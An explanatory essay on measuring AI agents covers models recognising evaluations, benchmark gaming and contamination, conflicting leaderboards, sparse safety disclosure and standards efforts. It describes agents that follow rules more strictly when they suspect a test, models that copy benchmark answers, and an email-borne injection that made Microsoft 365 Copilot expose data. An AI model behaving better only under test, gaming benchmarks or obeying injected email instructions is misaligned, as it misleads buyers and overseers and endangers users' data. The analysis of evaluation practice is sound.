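Keeping test tasks secret doesn't help if an agent recognises tests and behaves better in them. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could distinguish tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Both did better on records of agents at work than on ordinary chats. The models studied are now old, and newer ones may well be better at this.

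A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but if it does, the ranking of two agents can reverse. Suppose one refund agent follows the identity rule in 99% of conversations when it suspects a test and in 90% when it doesn't. If it recognises 80% of the test conversations, it will score 97.2% (0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 90%). A second agent that follows the rule in 96% of conversations, whether or not it suspects a test, will score lower but follow the rule more often with real customers, provided the first agent doesn't mistake them for testers. The shop could check for this by comparing each agent's test results with a sample of its real conversations and the payment ledger.

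### Scores that become targets

Zhao and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If shops chose refund agents by their rate of identity checks, vendors could raise that rate to 100% but make the service worse by having the agent demand identification from everyone, including people who only want to know the opening hours.

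On SWE-Bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Models improved, but some also copied answers, and about 30% of the tasks were broken, so nobody can tell from the score how much of the 57-point rise came from greater skill. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) notes that developers sometimes train models for a particular benchmark, and compares this to teaching a pupil to pass one exam.

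Replacing tasks that have become too easy keeps a benchmark informative but makes new scores no longer comparable with earlier ones. Epoch AI removed a chart-making task from its tests of office work because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Suppose a model scores 65% on average in five kinds of task and 100% in a sixth. Dropping the sixth lowers its average from 71% to 65%, although the model hasn't changed.

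### Equal on an index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI's tests of office work show how much a general score can leave out. Its staff took tasks from their own jobs, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the models' work by hand against the standard they expect of employees. A score of 100% means the model could take over the task.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met that standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tied at the top of Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. A buyer who relied on the index would have had no reason to prefer either.

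A score of 65% also doesn't mean that 65% of the work is done. Hong and colleagues explain that the models may have met the easier requirements and that somebody still has to find and fix the rest. In an earlier round of the tests, GPT-6 Astra gave the models under study too few tokens in its pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Its report could have met many formal requirements and still misled anyone who used it.

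The index averages over different abilities. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable led 167 to 164. A company that chose a coding agent by the overall index alone would have picked the weaker model for the job.

Hand-graded office work is also only a partial measure. Epoch AI uses only a few kinds of task, and its staff grade partly by house standards, such as how a chart should look. In the same month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first across 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but called it bad at software engineering. So within a few weeks, the two models were level on one measure and each was ahead on another. All three results can be correct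 because they cover different work, and none of them covers how either model handles a disputed refund.

### What developers leave out

Even a perfect test is of little use to buyers if vendors don't publish the results. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. It has 45 fields for each agent, on subjects such as its developer, its technical design, how much it does without approval, and its safety and evaluation. The researchers gave developers a chance to correct the entries.

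The researchers found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. They rated 13 agents as having the highest levels of autonomy, and developers had disclosed safety tests of the agent itself for only four of those.

A developer that leaves a field empty may still have run the tests. A careful company may keep its results private because customers would compare its honest 3% failure rate with a competitor that published nothing. As long as disclosure is voluntary, publishing a bad result hurts a company more than publishing none, so the published results are likely to make agents look better than they are. A buyer can get around this by making disclosure of the results a condition of the contract.

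Many developers publish tests of the model rather than of the whole agent. A shop may learn from these tests how often the model agrees to write something harmful, but not whether its refund agent obeys an instruction hidden in a customer's email. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues for assessing the whole system and cites in support a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since repaired. A specially written email could make the assistant expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. The danger came from combining a language model with access to both incoming mail and company files, so a test of the model alone could have missed it.

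### Why no common standard has settled this

In principle, a standards body could prescribe the test conditions and the form of the report. In the United States, that body would most likely be NIST, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an initiative for agents in February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three pillars: industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies; open-source protocols for agents; and research on agents' security and identity.

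None of the three pillars is specifically about measuring how well agents behave, but the law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects the initiative to cover testing and assurance. It also notes that NIST's work isn't binding but often influences what customers and supervisors require. NIST first asked for comments on the security of agents (due 9 March) and on their identity and permissions (due 2 April), and it planned listening sessions from April for finance, health care and education.

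Two NIST drafts from 2026 come closer to addressing the problem of comparison. Zhao quotes a statement in the evaluation draft, AI 200-2, that benchmarks "often measure proxies contained in datasets". The documentation draft, AI 300-1, covers only datasets and models, and leaves whole systems to future work. This is a serious gap for agents, because a document that described GPT-6 Astra perfectly but omitted the scaffold would fit both the 62.7% and the 99.9% results.

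In comments to NIST in September, Zhao proposed that evaluation records state exactly what was tested and that a model's documentation include the matching versions of its tool descriptions. Both changes would take little effort, and the first would have made the mistake about the 99.9% figure much easier to spot.

Standards bodies work by consensus, which takes time. The European standards for the AI Act have already missed a deadline, and work on them began well before most companies used agents. A standard that prescribed SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 would have been obsolete by July. The slow pace is meant to give people outside the largest companies time to object, but that is difficult when they can't readily read the drafts because they are confidential or expensive, as the European ones have been.

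Industry-led standards have an advantage because the companies that build agents know best how agents fail. But these companies would also help choose the tests that customers use to rank them. A company whose agents are fast but often break rules has a reason to argue for measuring speed and against counting violations.

Governments also have competing aims. In its announcement, NIST wrote of "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", while the European Commission wants standards that support the AI Act. Legal requirements differ too, so the same test result could be enough in one country but not in another. Even within a country, a hospital may accept a slow agent that asks many questions, while a shop may not.

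### One benchmark or shared reporting rules

The case for one shared benchmark is that vendors couldn't choose their own tests. If every vendor of refund agents had to run the same 1,000 conversations in the same environment, Vendor X couldn't write its own easy ones. Buyers would get a ranking they could understand, and a regulator could set a threshold. A shared test would also save money, because one expensive audit of its tasks and graders would benefit everyone who used it.

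The history of the coding benchmarks is a strong argument against relying on a single test. Every developer optimises for the same test, its tasks leak, and any mistake in it affects every agent's score. A single test would also have to cover very different jobs, and a score that mixed refunds, recruitment and medical advice would have all the weaknesses of a weighted average.

The alternative is to standardise the report and let each sector choose its tests. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Publishers of rankings would have to disclose audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked material, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the tasks if there is one. For an agent, the report should also include the six conditions from the comparison of Vendor X and Vendor Y, and the model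 and scaffold versions. A tester can publish all this without revealing the tasks, so the rule works with secret tests.

Qi and colleagues want to match metrics to the setting where an agent will work, and to use them to decide whether it is ready for release. Lupo and colleagues separate the requirements from the procedure for testing and recording results, so that requirements can vary between countries without changing the procedure. A European and an American retailer could then use the same log format and test of identity checks but set different thresholds.

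Even honest reports that follow the reporting rules can be impossible to compare. If Vendor X disclosed every row of the table, the shop would know that the agent's 96% came from an easier test, but not what the agent would have scored on Vendor Y's test. To rank the two agents, somebody has to run both on the same tasks. Small vendors may also struggle with the paperwork, which a large company can hire people to do.

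| | One benchmark for all agents | Shared reporting rules, with tests for each sector |
|---|---|---|
| A shop choosing a refund agent | Can rank all agents on general tasks, which may not resemble its own | Can see whether two results come from similar tests, and rank agents that took the same retail test |
| A regulator supervising recruitment agents | Can apply one threshold to everyone, but may miss discrimination if the tasks don't cover it | Can compare recruitment agents on discrimination, but not with agents in other sectors |
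| Either of them, after an update | Can compare old and new scores, unless the tasks have leaked | Can see what changed and whether the vendor repeated the test |

Shared reporting rules are the better place to start, because they remain useful if a benchmark fails and even a good benchmark needs them. Each sector then needs at least one common test, run by a tester independent of the vendors, with tasks the vendors can't see in advance. For refund agents, a group of shops could contribute anonymised disputes, use a new batch every quarter and run all the agents with the same refund limit. They should also publish the score of an agent that does nothing.
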